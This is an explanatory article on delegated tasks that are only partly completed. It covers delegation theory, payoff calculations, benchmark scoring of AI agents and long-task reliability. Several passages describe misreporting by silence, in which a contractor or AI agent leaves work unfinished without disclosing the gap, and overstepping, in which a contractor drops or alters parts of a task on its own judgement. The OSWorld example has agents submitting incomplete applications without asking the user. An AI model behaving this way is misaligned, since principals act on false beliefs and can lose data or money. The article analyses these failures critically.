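# When a delegated agent completes only part of the task: causes, detection and prevention

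## What it means to complete only part of a delegated task

Partial completion is a failure of delegation in which one agent gives a task to another, and the second completes part of it but the result the first wanted does not happen. An agent here is anything that acts on goals, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a piece of software. The agent that gives the task is the principal (called the "client" in older papers), and the agent that accepts it and acts on the principal's behalf is the contractor.

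Suppose a principal wants to switch off an old database on Friday and asks a contractor to move its 1,000 customer records to a new one. If the contractor moves only 900, the principal still cannot switch off the old database, because the other 100 records exist only there.

By the end of the 1990s, researchers on multi-agent systems, the part of computer science that deals with autonomous agents working together or in competition, had a name for completing only part of a delegated task, "sub help". The term comes from a theory of delegation that Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone developed at Italy's National Research Council in Rome. They published *Delegation Conflicts* (1997) in the proceedings of a European workshop, and a year later they argued in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998) that the field needed a general theory. One of their reasons, which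 bears on unfinished work, was that people often explain what an agent is in terms of a "task" and acting "on behalf of" someone, and that explanation has no foundation until somebody says what an agent takes on when it accepts a task.

### Tasks, delegation and adoption

Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, build the theory from two attitudes, delegation and adoption. In delegation, an agent needs or likes another agent's action and includes it in its own plan. In adoption, an agent has a goal because another agent has it, and only for as long as the other agent does. So if the principal decides on Wednesday to keep the old database for another year, the contractor's goal lapses too, and stopping at 900 records is not a failure.

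The object that passes between them is a task, which Falcone and Castelfranchi define as a pair:

τ = (α, g)

Here the task τ is a pair made up of an action α and the state of the world g that results from it. Delegates(A B τ) means that A delegates the task to B, and Adopts(B A τ) means that B adopts it for A. If A delegates an action, A also delegates some result of it. If A delegates a result, A also delegates at least one action that produces it, though A may not know which one. In the migration, α is copying the records and g is the state in which the new database holds all 1,000.

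A sub-goal is a state that the delegated goal g requires but that does not amount to g. In the migration, "these 900 records are in the new database" is a sub-goal. So is "the new database has a table with the right columns", which the contractor reaches before moving any records. Partial completion occurs when the contractor achieves a sub-goal but not g, and the part left undone, here 100 records, is the remainder. The two parties can disagree in good faith about whether the job is finished, because a contractor that ran the whole copying procedure may judge by the action α while the principal judges by g.

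Not all delegation involves an agreement. IGI Global's *What is Goal-Delegation*, a handbook definition, requires only an expectation, which is a prediction combined with a wish. One agent counts on what another will do, and the other may be unaware of it. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this weak delegation. Suppose another department runs a nightly backup that includes customer records, and the principal relies on it without any arrangement. If the backup covers only 900 records, the principal is 100 short, but nobody has broken a promise. This shortfall is not sub help, because sub help is a kind of adoption and so requires a contractor that took on the goal.

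The stronger form, strict delegation, is a contract. Before there is any agreement, the principal has τ as a goal, believes that some contractor has the power to achieve it, and prefers to achieve it through that contractor, while the contractor believes that it has this power. Once the two have agreed, all of this becomes mutual belief: each party believes it and believes that the other does too. Falcone and Castelfranchi then add further mutual beliefs that only the agreement brings about:

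- The principal believes that the contractor will achieve τ in time.
- The principal has the goal that the contractor achieve τ, and also the goal of not achieving τ by itself.
- The contractor has a social commitment to the principal to achieve τ.
- The contractor believes that τ is the principal's goal, and intends to achieve it for the principal.

The second item explains much of the harm in partial completion. A principal that has a contract relies on the contractor to do the task, so nobody else is copying the last 100 records during the week. Little of this list concerns the facts. Both parties believe that the contractor can move 1,000 records, for example, but they may both be wrong.

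Timothy Norman and Chris Reed, computer scientists at Aberdeen and Dundee, instead treat delegation through responsibility. Their paper *A Logic of Delegation* aims to describe how agents acquire, transfer and discharge it. On that approach, one would ask whether migrating 900 records discharges a responsibility for 1,000, and the two parties' beliefs would matter less. The Italian account is more useful for studying causes because it breaks the contract into separate beliefs and intentions, any one of which can go wrong while the others hold.

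### How much the principal specifies

Principals differ in how much they spell out. At one extreme, the principal prescribes the whole procedure and the contractor only has to execute it, as in "run this export script at six o'clock, then run this import script". Falcone and Castelfranchi call this "close" delegation. At the other extreme, the principal states a result and leaves the plan to the contractor, as in "see to it that we can switch the old database off on Friday". This is open delegation. Besides the domain action, the contractor must search for a plan, apply it, and sometimes decide between alternatives.

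Delegation cannot be fully specified, as Castelfranchi and Falcone (2002) state in *Conflicts within and for Collaboration*. According to the theory, even a careful and skilled principal leaves some details open, and a longer instruction cannot always supply them. The principal is ignorant of parts of the world in which the contractor will act, and success often depends on local, up-to-date knowledge that nobody has when the task is delegated. Even a contractor with a complete script has to monitor and adapt its own movements while it works.

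In their 1999 paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi concede that the more able a contractor is to plan and choose for itself, the more likely its solution is to differ from what the principal expected. They also observe that the two parties can read the same specification at different levels of detail. For example, a principal who says "Move the customer records" may mean the records of every customer the firm has ever had, while the contractor may think it means only those in the main table.

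When the principal delegates openly and hands over only part of its plan, the contractor may not know the rest of the plan, and the principal may not know how the contractor carries out its share. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe the result as a plan "that they do not share and that nobody knows fully". In the migration, the principal knows about Friday but not how the records are moved. The contractor knows that a batch of 100 uses an odd format, but may not know that the other 900 are of no use for the switch-off without them.

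### The levels of help

Because the contractor has some discretion, what it adopts can differ from what the principal delegated. Castelfranchi and Falcone sort these differences into levels of help. *Redefining User Expectations* (2023), a museum-robot paper that draws on their theory, gives the complete list of seven. Six of them differ only in how much of the result the contractor delivers and whether it follows the principal's plan. In the grid below, the principal has prescribed an export script for the migration.

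| | The contractor keeps the plan | The contractor changes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Less than the delegated result** | *Sub help.* It runs the script and stops after 900 records. | *Critical sub help.* It restores a backup instead, and the backup holds only 900 records. |
| **The delegated result** | *Literal help.* It runs the script and moves all 1,000. | *Critical help.* It restores a complete backup, and all 1,000 arrive. |
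| **More than the delegated result** | *Over help.* It runs the script, moves all 1,000, and also connects the firm's website to the new database. | *Critical over help.* It restores a complete backup and also connects the website. |

The seventh level, hyper-critical help, is outside the grid. The contractor sets the delegated task aside to serve an interest of the principal that the principal had not considered. For example, a contractor might find that the new database is unencrypted and spend the week on encryption instead of moving any records.

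In sub help, the agent keeps to the plan but delivers less than the full result. Under the 2023 definition, the contractor "satisfies just a sub-goal of the delegated task". Partial completion, as defined above, covers every case where the result falls short, whether or not the plan changed, because a principal with 100 records missing on Friday has the same problem however the agent handled the other 900.

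The 1999 paper lists literal help, over help, critical help, critical over help and hyper-critical help, but not sub help. The word "sub" appears once, in the phrase "sub/over/critical help", in a passage about contractors that exceed what their role permits. Sub help is probably missing because Falcone and Castelfranchi say there that they are mainly interested in conflicts that come from a contractor's wish to help beyond the request, and a contractor that delivers 900 records out of 1,000 has not gone beyond the request. *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2000) does name sub help, first in a list of possible mismatches between the delegation and the help.

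Because the theory emphasizes generous contractors, its account of conflict does not transfer safely to sub help. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that conflicts over extra help usually end quickly because the contractor means well and the principal has entitled it to take such initiatives. In their sense, a contractor is entitled to act when both parties know that the principal has committed itself not to oppose the action or be astonished by it. A contractor that stops at 900 records may or may not mean well, and a principal that agreed to the pursuit of 1,000 has made no commitment to be unsurprised by 900.

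The definitions also leave unclear whether the contractor ever intended to complete the whole task. The term "level of adoption" suggests a choice made at the start, as when a contractor takes on 900 records and never intends to do the rest. In *Redefining User Expectations*, however, the robot also gives sub help when it adopts the full task and fails at it but still reaches a sub-goal. Partial completion covers both cases, and the outcome is the same, but a remedy for one may not help with the other, since a clearer statement of the goal will do little for a contractor that aimed at 1,000 records and fell short.

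### Neighbouring failures

A contractor that refuses the task has not adopted it, so there is no contract. The principal never comes to believe that the records will arrive in time, so it keeps trying to get them and can look for someone else the same day. But if the contractor accepts the task and then does none of it without telling the principal, the principal continues to rely on it.

Total failure involves adoption but leaves nothing usable. For example, the transfer crashes on Thursday night and the new database undoes every change, leaving the principal where it began. The boundary between total failure and partial completion is less sharp than the others, because almost any contractor that tries achieves something the goal requires, even if only a working password to the new system. On a strict reading of "sub-goal", total failure would hardly ever occur. A sensible test is whether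 someone who took over the job could start from what the contractor left behind. Nine hundred transferred records pass this test, but a password barely does. Whether the principal gains anything from the part as it stands is a separate question.

A contractor who reaches the goal by a different plan has completed the task unless the principal also relied on other results of the original plan. Suppose the export script also wrote a log that the auditors require, and the contractor restored a backup instead. The log was part of what the principal delegated, even if no one mentioned it, so the task is incomplete without it. Distinguishing critical help from critical sub help therefore requires knowing which results of the plan the principal relied on.

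The hardest case to distinguish from partial completion is one in which the principal asked for the wrong thing. If the principal miscounts and asks for 900 records to be moved when it has 1,000, a contractor that moves 900 gives full literal help, meeting the delegated goal without achieving the principal's actual purpose. Falcone and Castelfranchi allow for this kind of error. Because a principal's knowledge is limited, its request can be useless, self-defeating or dangerous to its other goals, or there can be a better way to serve them. Cantucci and Falcone give an example in *A Cognitive Approach to Model Intelligent Collaboration in Human-Robot Interaction*. A visitor in a wheelchair asks a museum robot for a tour that includes a newly decorated room. Literal help produces a tour that ends with that room, but the robot can foresee a queue there, and the museum may close before the visitor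 gets in.

Whether a case counts as partial completion depends on how the principal worded the request. If the principal said "move these 900 records", the 100 missing records are the principal's mistake. If the principal said "see to it that we can switch off on Friday", finding out how many records there were was part of the contractor's job, so moving only 900 is partial completion.

Hyper-critical help can also look like sub help from outside. If the contractor held back 100 records because those customers had asked the firm to delete their data, it would also deliver 900. This differs from sub help because the contractor left the task incomplete to serve another of the principal's interests, one the principal would probably endorse on hearing of it.

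The remainder of a partially completed task is disclosed if the contractor tells the principal that it exists, and undisclosed otherwise. If the contractor reports on Wednesday that 100 records remain, the principal can revise its beliefs, take the work back or postpone the switch-off. If the remainder is undisclosed, the contract's mutual beliefs persist after they have become false, and the principal may switch off the old database relying on them, unless somebody has checked the work.

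### Four routes to 900 records

The number 900 doesn't show why the contractor stopped. In their 1999 paper, Castelfranchi and Falcone say that a contractor may act with less autonomy than the principal expected "in case of lack of competence, of conditions, or of knowledge". In *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent* (2001), they add that a contractor may adjust its own autonomy because it has more or less confidence in itself or in outside circumstances than the principal does. A contractor with low confidence might therefore narrow the task before it has failed at anything.

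These pointers mostly concern what the contractor can do, or thinks it can do. The 2000 article and the 2002 chapter both set aside conflicts that come from misunderstanding or from the contractor's own interests. That is a reasonable limit for a theory of collaboration, but it excludes two of the most common explanations for unfinished work, which are that the contractor preferred to do something else or thought it had finished.

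A wider list of causes has four entries, and each upsets a different part of the contract.

- **Inability:** the contractor intends to move all 1,000 records, but the last 100 use a format that it cannot read, so the shared belief in its power to do the task was false.
- **Inconvenience:** the contractor could convert the last 100 by hand, but the work would cost it more than it stands to gain, and it gives up the intention to finish.
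- **A belief that the principal can finish:** the contractor leaves the last 100 because it supposes that the principal can easily move them itself, although the principal made the contract in order not to.
- **Mistaking the part for the whole:** the contractor takes the 900 records in the main table to be all the records there are, and so pursues a smaller goal than the one the principal has.

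## What a finished part is worth to the principal

Whatever the cause, the principal ends up with 900 of the 1,000 records. The contractor has done 90 percent of the copying, but the principal may have much less than 90 percent of what it wanted, and may even be worse off than before it delegated.

### How the parts add up

Castelfranchi and Falcone start from what agents believe and intend. *Quantitative Modeling of Complex Computational Task Environments* (Decker and Lesser, 1993) argued that for some purposes it is more realistic and convenient to start from the task and its environment. Decker and Lesser's group at the University of Massachusetts developed TAEMS (Task Analysis, Environmental Modeling and Simulation), a language for describing what agents have to do and how the parts of that work depend on each other.

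In *The Taems White Paper*, Horling, Lesser and colleagues explain that a TAEMS description is essentially a tree. The top node is a goal that an agent may try to achieve, the tasks below it are sub-goals, and the methods at the bottom are the basic actions an agent can carry out. Executing a method produces some amount of "quality". Each task has a rule for calculating its own quality from the qualities of the parts beneath it. The language has eleven such rules, and three of the simplest are sum, maximum and minimum.

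We can apply them to the migration by dividing the 1,000 records into ten batches of 100. We assume that a batch has a quality of 10 once it is in the new database and 0 until then, and that the contractor moves nine batches.

| Rule | Nine batches moved | All ten moved | A job that fits the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 90 | 100 | Sending every customer a newsletter |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 | Finding one customer who will give a reference |
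| Minimum | 0 | 10 | Switching off the old database |

When nine of ten batches are finished, the principal gets 90 percent of the value under the sum rule. Under the maximum rule, the first batch provides all the value and the other eight add nothing. Under the minimum rule, the work is worth only as much as its worst part, so the nine finished batches are worth nothing without the tenth. Switching off the database follows the minimum rule, because the principal cannot safely do it while the database holds the only copy of anything the principal needs.

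The contractor and the principal may apply different rules without noticing. A contractor that sees only its own branch of the tree can reasonably add up its batches and get 90, while the principal's higher-level goal is still at 0. Horling and colleagues point out that the effect of an agent's work may be impossible to measure locally, so one has to measure its contribution to a higher-level goal. TAEMS can also represent links between branches. If one action "enables" another, the second cannot succeed until the first has. Copying the records enables a safe switch-off in this sense. Goals also have deadlines, so a tenth batch that arrives on Saturday adds nothing to a goal that was due on Friday.

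The same shortfall can fit either rule, depending on the principal's plans. In *ChatGPT Agent*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) reports that an early consumer agent he asked to fill an online grocery cart added 15 of the 16 items but missed the onions. Most shoppers would apply the sum rule and buy onions on the way home, but someone planning to make onion soup would not apply it.

### The payoffs of the migration

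The minimum rule gives 0 both when the contractor moves nothing and when it moves 900 records. That isn't quite right, because a principal that knows about the missing 100 has much less left to do. The rule can also be too optimistic, because quality in this tree never drops below 0, whereas a principal can lose something it already had. The following payoffs account for both problems. The figures are invented, on a scale where a completed migration is worth 100 to the principal.

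| What happens | Payoff to the principal |
|---|---|
| The contractor moves all 1,000 records. | 100 |
| The contractor moves none, and the old database stays on. | 0 |
| The contractor moves 900 and tells the principal, which finishes the job at a cost of 20. | 80 |
| The contractor moves 900, nobody mentions the rest, and the principal switches off the old database. | −200 |

The last payoff is negative because the switch-off destroys the only copy of 100 records.

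Undisclosed partial work can therefore be worse than no work. The principal would have been 200 better off with a contractor that did nothing than with one that moved 900 records and didn't disclose that the rest were missing. Anyone who opened an empty database would notice the problem, but a database with 900 customers looks much like one with 1,000, so the principal switches the old one off.

Silence does not always end in a loss, since somebody may happen to count the records in time. Let p be the probability that the principal discovers the gap before Friday and finishes the job at the same cost of 20. The expected payoff of undisclosed partial work is then

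80p − 200(1 − p) = 280p − 200

This is above 0 only if p is greater than 5/7, about 71 percent. A principal less likely than that to notice would do better with a contractor that does nothing.

A similar calculation shows how reliable a contractor must be if nobody checks its work. Suppose it either moves everything, with probability q, or stops at 900 without saying so. The expected payoff is 100q − 200(1 − q), which is positive only if q exceeds two-thirds. Lee concluded from his tests that an agent that frequently does the wrong thing is "often worse than useless". With these payoffs, "frequently" would mean more than one time in three.

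Both thresholds depend on the size of the loss. If the firm kept a copy of the old database for a year, the loss might be 10 instead of 200, and the principal would need only a one-in-nine chance of noticing the gap for silent partial work to be better than no work.

### Satisfying a request whole-heartedly

The payoffs depend only on what happens, but a principal that expects to delegate again also has reason to care how it happens. Norman and Reed use a distinction from the philosopher Charles Hamblin, who studied imperatives, sentences that tell someone to do something. An imperative is satisfied "extensionally" if what it calls for comes about, no matter how. "Whole-hearted" satisfaction also depends on what the agent was doing throughout.

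The definition uses possible worlds, meaning complete courses that events could take. A strategy for an agent specifies what it will do at each moment, given everything that could have happened up to then. For an imperative i, an agent x has an i-strategy from time t if

W_strat(x, q_t) ⊆ W_i

Here q_t is the strategy, W_strat(x, q_t) is the set of worlds in which x does what the strategy specifies, and W_i is the set of worlds in which i is extensionally satisfied. If x follows the strategy, then i is extensionally satisfied. No agent can settle every future deed in advance, so Hamblin also allows a partial i-strategy, a set of i-strategies that the agent has not yet chosen between. An agent satisfies an imperative whole-heartedly if, at every moment after receiving it, the agent has a partial i-strategy and acts on it.

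Suppose the contractor copies 900 records and loses interest, and another department's backup happens to restore the other 100 on Thursday. All 1,000 records are in the new database, so the instruction has extensional satisfaction, and the principal gets its 100. But the contractor did not satisfy the instruction whole-heartedly. Hamblin, whom Norman and Reed quote, excludes from whole-hearted satisfaction any case where one could say "It only came about by accident". A principal that looks only at the result would hire this contractor again, even though there may be no backup to restore the missing records next time.

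The definition can also be used to identify when the failure began. If the contractor drops the last batch on Wednesday and doesn't intend to return to it, the contractor stops satisfying the instruction whole-heartedly that day, even though the deadline is two days away and the records could still arrive.

A contractor that tries hard and fails is harder to classify. Hamblin observes that people sometimes still want to say "He did everything he could" when the result is missing. Suppose the contractor works through to Friday, but a fire in the server room stops it at 900 records. Taken literally, the definition does not cover this contractor, because an i-strategy must lead to the result in every world where the agent follows it, and no strategy for moving records can rule out a fire. The informal idea is less strict than the formal one, and probably closer to how a principal would judge.

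Whole-hearted satisfaction does not require the contractor to do all the work itself. In one of Norman and Reed's examples, an agent who has to submit a report passes the job to a subordinate. A contractor that cannot read the last 100 records could ask someone who can, unless the principal has forbidden delegating. Telling the principal on Wednesday can serve the same purpose, because all 1,000 records could still arrive.

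Norman and Reed's logic also answers the question of whether moving 900 records discharges a responsibility for 1,000. They write SₓA for "agent x is responsible for achieving A", and two of their axioms are

SₓA → A

Sₓ(A ∧ B) ↔ SₓA ∧ SₓB

Let A be "the first 900 records are in the new database" and B be "the other 100 are in the new database". By the first axiom, an agent is responsible for achieving something only if it is true. B is false on Friday, so nobody is responsible for achieving A and B together. By the second axiom, achieving A and B together means achieving each of them. The contractor can get full credit for the 900 records without having done what the principal asked.

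### Why a principal objects to a changed task

A contractor that leaves out 100 records has changed the task. Falcone and Castelfranchi give three reasons a principal may object to a change. They had in mind contractors that do more than asked, but the reasons apply at least as well to contractors that do less.

One problem is lack of coordination. The principal's plan usually has many actions, which the principal may have given to several agents. If one agent changes its part without regard to the whole, the change can interfere with the other parts or waste effort. Suppose a contractor is copying 1,000 customer records to a new database, and the principal has told the billing department to send Friday's invoices from it. If the contractor stops at 900, 100 customers get no invoice. If the principal hears nothing all week, becomes nervous and hires a second contractor to copy everything,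 that contractor spends most of its time on records that are already there.

The principal may also disagree with the contractor about results, because it knows or believes that the work will not have the effect the contractor expects. For example, the contractor might skip the last 100 records because those customers have not ordered anything for years, while the principal knows that the firm must keep the records for a tax inspection. But the principal can be mistaken. If the 100 records are really duplicates, it may be objecting to a job that is effectively complete.

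The remaining ground for objection is the contractor's role. Even if the 100 records are duplicates and nothing goes wrong, the decision to leave them out may not have been the contractor's to make. Falcone and Castelfranchi connect this kind of conflict with power, jobs and subordination, and say that it goes beyond their analysis of plans. The payoffs above don't measure it either. A principal could receive the full payoff of 100 and still reasonably object that a contractor willing to discard data on its own judgement will one day discard the wrong data.

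All three objections are weaker if the contractor reports the gap before the deadline. The principal can then warn the billing department, correct a mistake about the tax inspection, and decide for itself whether the 100 records matter.

### How benchmarks score unfinished work

Researchers compare AI agents by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a grading procedure. Whoever designs a benchmark has to decide what an unfinished task should score. Two common measures resemble the sum and minimum rules, and *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that explore unfamiliar software, gives formulas for both. If there are N tasks, and sᵢ is the agent's score on task i, from 0 to 1, then

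Partial = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

Benchmarks often use checkpoints to score a single task. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes MacAgentBench, a set of 676 macOS tasks. In tasks that span several applications, each checkpoint covers one sub-goal, so an agent that finishes three steps out of four earns partial credit. With one checkpoint per batch, the migration would score 0.9. On a benchmark containing only this task, the contractor would have a Partial score of 90 and a Binary score of 0.

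An earlier benchmark mixed the two measures. In TheAgentCompany (2024), Xu and colleagues simulated a small software company and scored each task as

S = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × S_full

where S_full is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. An agent therefore loses half the available credit as soon as it misses anything. The 900-record migration scores 0.45, which is closer to its worth under the minimum rule, but it is still a positive score for something that may cost the principal 200.

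The gap between the two measures is wide on long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 desktop jobs, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered over several accounts. The median job takes a person about 1.6 hours, and jobs have 27.25 checkpoints on average. The benchmark added partial credit because pass-or-fail scoring gives the same 0 to an agent that achieves nothing and to one that does most of the work but misses a final check. The table shows three models from the first half of 2026, all allowed to take several actions per step. The last column is calculated from the other two.

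| Model | Jobs completed (%) | Partial score (%) | Average score on uncompleted jobs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 | 38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 | 42 |

GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 but completes noticeably fewer jobs. A principal that went by partial scores would choose the wrong model for a task like the switch-off, where only completion counts. The gap between partial scores and completion also grows with the length of the job. The two models complete 20 to 24 percent of jobs that take a person less than 45 minutes and none that take more than 163 minutes, but partial scores on the longest jobs stay high.

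Other papers report OSWorld 2.0 scores that are not comparable with these. *RSIAgent* uses a later release and only the 82 tasks that run offline. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses all 108 tasks, but it lets the agent operate the screen and also type shell commands, which the main official tests typically do not allow. The two set-ups also use different models to judge open-ended results and to play the user who answers the agent's questions. A higher score in one of these papers could come from a better agent, an easier selection of tasks, a more convenient tool or a more lenient judge.

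The same caution applies to newer models on newer benchmarks. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve models on 100 everyday tasks in November 2026, using up to five "harnesses", the software through which a model reads files and takes actions. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5 percent of attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4 percent, while the weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, passed 18.8 percent. The difference between 62.5 percent here and 20.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0 doesn't show that agents became three times as good at finishing, because the tasks differ as well as the models, and a typical ShellBench run lasts only a few minutes.

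ShellBench gives no partial credit. On most tasks, an AI judge checks a list of criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. One task asks for a restaurant that a whole dinner party can reach, afford and eat at, and also asks which files settled the budget and timing. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant but only 152 passed, and 331 failed only because they did not name the required files. Those 331 received the same grade as an attempt that chose a closed restaurant. Whether that is fair depends on the principal. The omission makes almost no difference to a principal who just wants dinner, but one who has to justify the expense may need the files.

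All-or-nothing grading seems more appropriate for another ShellBench task, where the agent's plan has to keep a child's school pickup covered. The plan failed to do this in 422 of 531 attempts (79.5 percent). A plan that never mentions the pickup also fails. Koc and colleagues classify this as a safety criterion and say that, of the ten safety criteria agents failed most often in the tasks they plan to publish, six can likewise be failed by omission. As with the 100 records, the rest of the plan may be good, but someone relying on it could leave a child waiting at school.

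With this kind of grading, a single mistake by the judge can fail an otherwise complete attempt. Koc and colleagues compared the judge with human graders on 278 individual decisions. The two agreed on 89.9 percent, but the humans confirmed only 64 of the judge's 80 fails. The researchers also had the judge grade 40 submissions several times, and its verdict changed on six.

Partial scores give credit for unfinished work, but they leave out most of what the principal needs to know. A score of 0.9 does not show which tenth is missing or how much work it would take to supply. One task in OSWorld 2.0 is to apply for a DS-2019, a document that exchange visitors to the United States need. Some agents submitted the application without the required financial evidence instead of asking the user for it. The fields they completed correctly may be progress, but the application may be useless to the applicant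 without that evidence.

The score also doesn't usually depend on whether the agent disclosed the gap. A script that inspects only the final state of a computer will give the same result either way. Two contractors that each complete one migration in five and stop at 900 records in the other four will both have a Partial score of 92 and a Binary score of 20. A contractor that always reports the missing records is worth an average of 84 per migration to its principal. One that never reports them is worth an average of −140 if its principal switches off the old database every time.

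## Inability: the contractor cannot do the rest

A contractor that intends to move all 1,000 records may stop at 900 because it cannot move the others. How to help it finish depends on what it lacks.

| Missing | Why the last 100 records stay behind | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | They use an old format that the contractor does not know how to convert. | A more capable contractor |
| Information | They list prices without a currency, and the contractor does not know which one applies. | An answer from someone who knows |
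| Permission | The contractor's account cannot open the folder that holds them. | Wider access |
| Resources | The new database has run out of disk space. | More disk space |
| Time | Converting them takes two days, and it is already Thursday evening. | An earlier start or a later deadline |

Falcone and Castelfranchi list only competence, conditions and knowledge, which cover the same kinds of inability if permission, resources and time all count as conditions. In practice the kinds overlap. A contractor that cannot convert the old format by Friday might learn to do so by the end of the month, so it lacks time as well as skill. The delegator can find out what is missing by supplying one thing at a time and checking whether the contractor then finishes.

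The contractor can find some obstacles before it accepts the task. On Monday it can compare the size of the old database with the free space in the new one, or try to open every folder. Other obstacles tend to appear midway, as when nobody notices the old format until the contractor reaches those records. A contractor that finds the obstacle on Monday can still decline or offer to move 900 records, whereas by Thursday the principal has spent most of the week relying on it to move all 1,000.

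### How both parties come to be wrong

If the principal and the contractor both believe the contractor can do the task, that is weak evidence that it can. The principal may be confident because the contractor accepted the task, and the contractor may be confident because the principal, who knows the database, chose it.

A record of past success is better evidence, but it often comes from shorter jobs. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), nine language models had to follow a hidden chain, inspecting each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B reached the end in every trial with two or four links, in 87 percent of trials with eight, and in 13 percent with sixteen. DeepSeek-V3 also succeeded in every trial with up to four links, but in only 27 percent with sixteen. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so these figures are a poor guide to current agents. But a principal that had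 tested either model on four links would have had no reason to expect it to fail at sixteen.

In open delegation, the principal also relies on abilities it may not have seen the contractor use. Falcone and Castelfranchi mention not only planning but also persisting with the chosen plan, providing the necessary resources, and controlling one's own performance. For example, a contractor that is excellent at copying records can still be bad at noticing that the disk is nearly full.

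Contractors can overrate themselves too, and some evidence suggests that language models are slow to recognise impossible steps. For *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), human annotators reviewed recorded agent runs on 305 desktop tasks and marked whether the agent's sub-goal at each step was feasible. They answered "infeasible" 15.3 percent of the time, for example when a sub-goal called for a menu option that did not exist. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a judge, did so 9.7 percent of the time without explicit reasoning and 5.1 percent at its highest reasoning setting. Wang and colleagues suggest that more reasoning made the model overestimate feasibility, but they note that a missing option can be hard to distinguish from one hidden in an unopened submenu. The model was judging recorded runs, and it might be more or less optimistic when deciding whether to accept a task itself.

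Sometimes neither party makes a mistake. The belief that the contractor can do the whole task may be true on Monday and become false on Wednesday, when an administrator withdraws the contractor's access.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

A contractor can be very good at every step of a task and still be unlikely to finish it. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the contractor succeeds at each with probability 0.99, and the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the chances of another. On average the contractor does 99 percent of the steps. The probability that it does all of them is

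0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

If a contractor has a 99 percent chance of completing each step, and failures are independent, it will miss at least one step in about 40 percent of 50-step jobs. In those jobs it will miss 1.3 steps on average. With 100 steps, the chance of completing them all falls to 37 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of completing all 50 steps, the contractor would need about a 99.9 percent chance of completing each one.

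The average of 99 percent holds only if the contractor can carry on after a failed step, for example by skipping a bad record and copying the next. If every step needs the one before it, the first failure ends the job. The chance of finishing is still 60 percent, but the average share done drops to 78 percent.

Steps are rarely independent in practice, and whether assuming independence overestimates or underestimates the share of jobs finished depends on why. One reason is that some jobs are harder than others. Suppose the contractor succeeds at every step in half of all jobs and at 98 percent of steps in the other half. It still averages 99 percent per step, but it now finishes 68 percent of jobs, because the failures cluster in the hard ones. In the extreme case, a single cause such as a wrong password makes either every step fail or none, and the contractor finishes 99 percent of jobs.

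*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) found that a language model is more likely to make a mistake when its context, the text it is working from, already contains its own earlier mistakes. This lowers the share of steps it completes, but it need not lower its chance of completing all of them, because a run with one uncorrected mistake is already incomplete. If the contractor succeeds at 99 percent of steps until its first mistake, it finishes 60 percent of 50-step jobs, however it performs after a mistake. If 99 percent is instead its average over whole runs, including the weaker performance after mistakes, its success rate before any mistake must be higher, so it finishes more than 60 percent.

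The contractor finishes fewer jobs than the simple calculation predicts when later steps are harder than the ones on which the principal measured its reliability. If it is 99 percent reliable on each of the first 25 steps and 97 percent reliable on each of the last 25, it finishes only 36 percent of jobs. A contractor that is 99 percent reliable at every step but notices and fixes half of its mistakes is in effect 99.5 percent reliable, and it finishes 78 percent.

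Data from the research organisation METR allow a rough check. METR rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) calculates that an agent with the same risk of failure in every minute's worth of work should succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks about a third as long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the tasks had to be four to six times shorter. An agent that succeeds at half of hour-long tasks would therefore reach 80 percent at 10 to 15 minutes, rather than the 20 minutes expected if the risk were constant.

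Ord later concluded that the risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curve of success rate against task length cannot establish this. The same curve can arise when the risk is constant within every task but some tasks are harder than others, because the hard tasks cause failures even at short lengths while the easy ones keep the success rate up at long lengths. The curve is also compatible with a risk that rises within each task.

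Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that METR's repeated runs of the same task were unanimous (all successes or all failures) in 83 percent of cases, against about 60 percent if runs were independent. Zhao's own analysis of five leading models in an earlier METR release is evidence against a risk of failure that stays constant or falls. However, it depends on assumptions that the data cannot verify, and in a later release the result changes with how METR obtained the human times. Because repeated runs usually agree, an agent that has failed a task once is likely to fail it again, so a principal may achieve less by asking it to try again than by changing what it has to work with.

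### Sub help in the museum robot

The museum robot in *Collaborative Autonomy* (Cantucci and Falcone, 2022), which is built on delegation theory, gives sub help only when it tries literal or critical help and fails. It never sets out to do only part of the task, because Cantucci and Falcone had in mind a robot whose overriding goal is to achieve the user's goals, with no competing interests that would make finishing inconvenient. This restriction is reasonable for designing a helpful robot, but it limits sub help to cases of inability.

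*Redefining User Expectations* describes the main experiment with this model, which took place at the Palazzo delle Esposizioni in Rome with 84 visitors and a small humanoid robot called Nao. The robot asked visitors about their favourite artistic period, the periods they disliked and how much crowding they could tolerate. Every visitor took two virtual tours on a screen, one with each type of help, in varying order. For literal help, the robot chose the most important works from the visitor's favourite period. For critical help, it could include other periods and tried to avoid rooms with simulated crowds.

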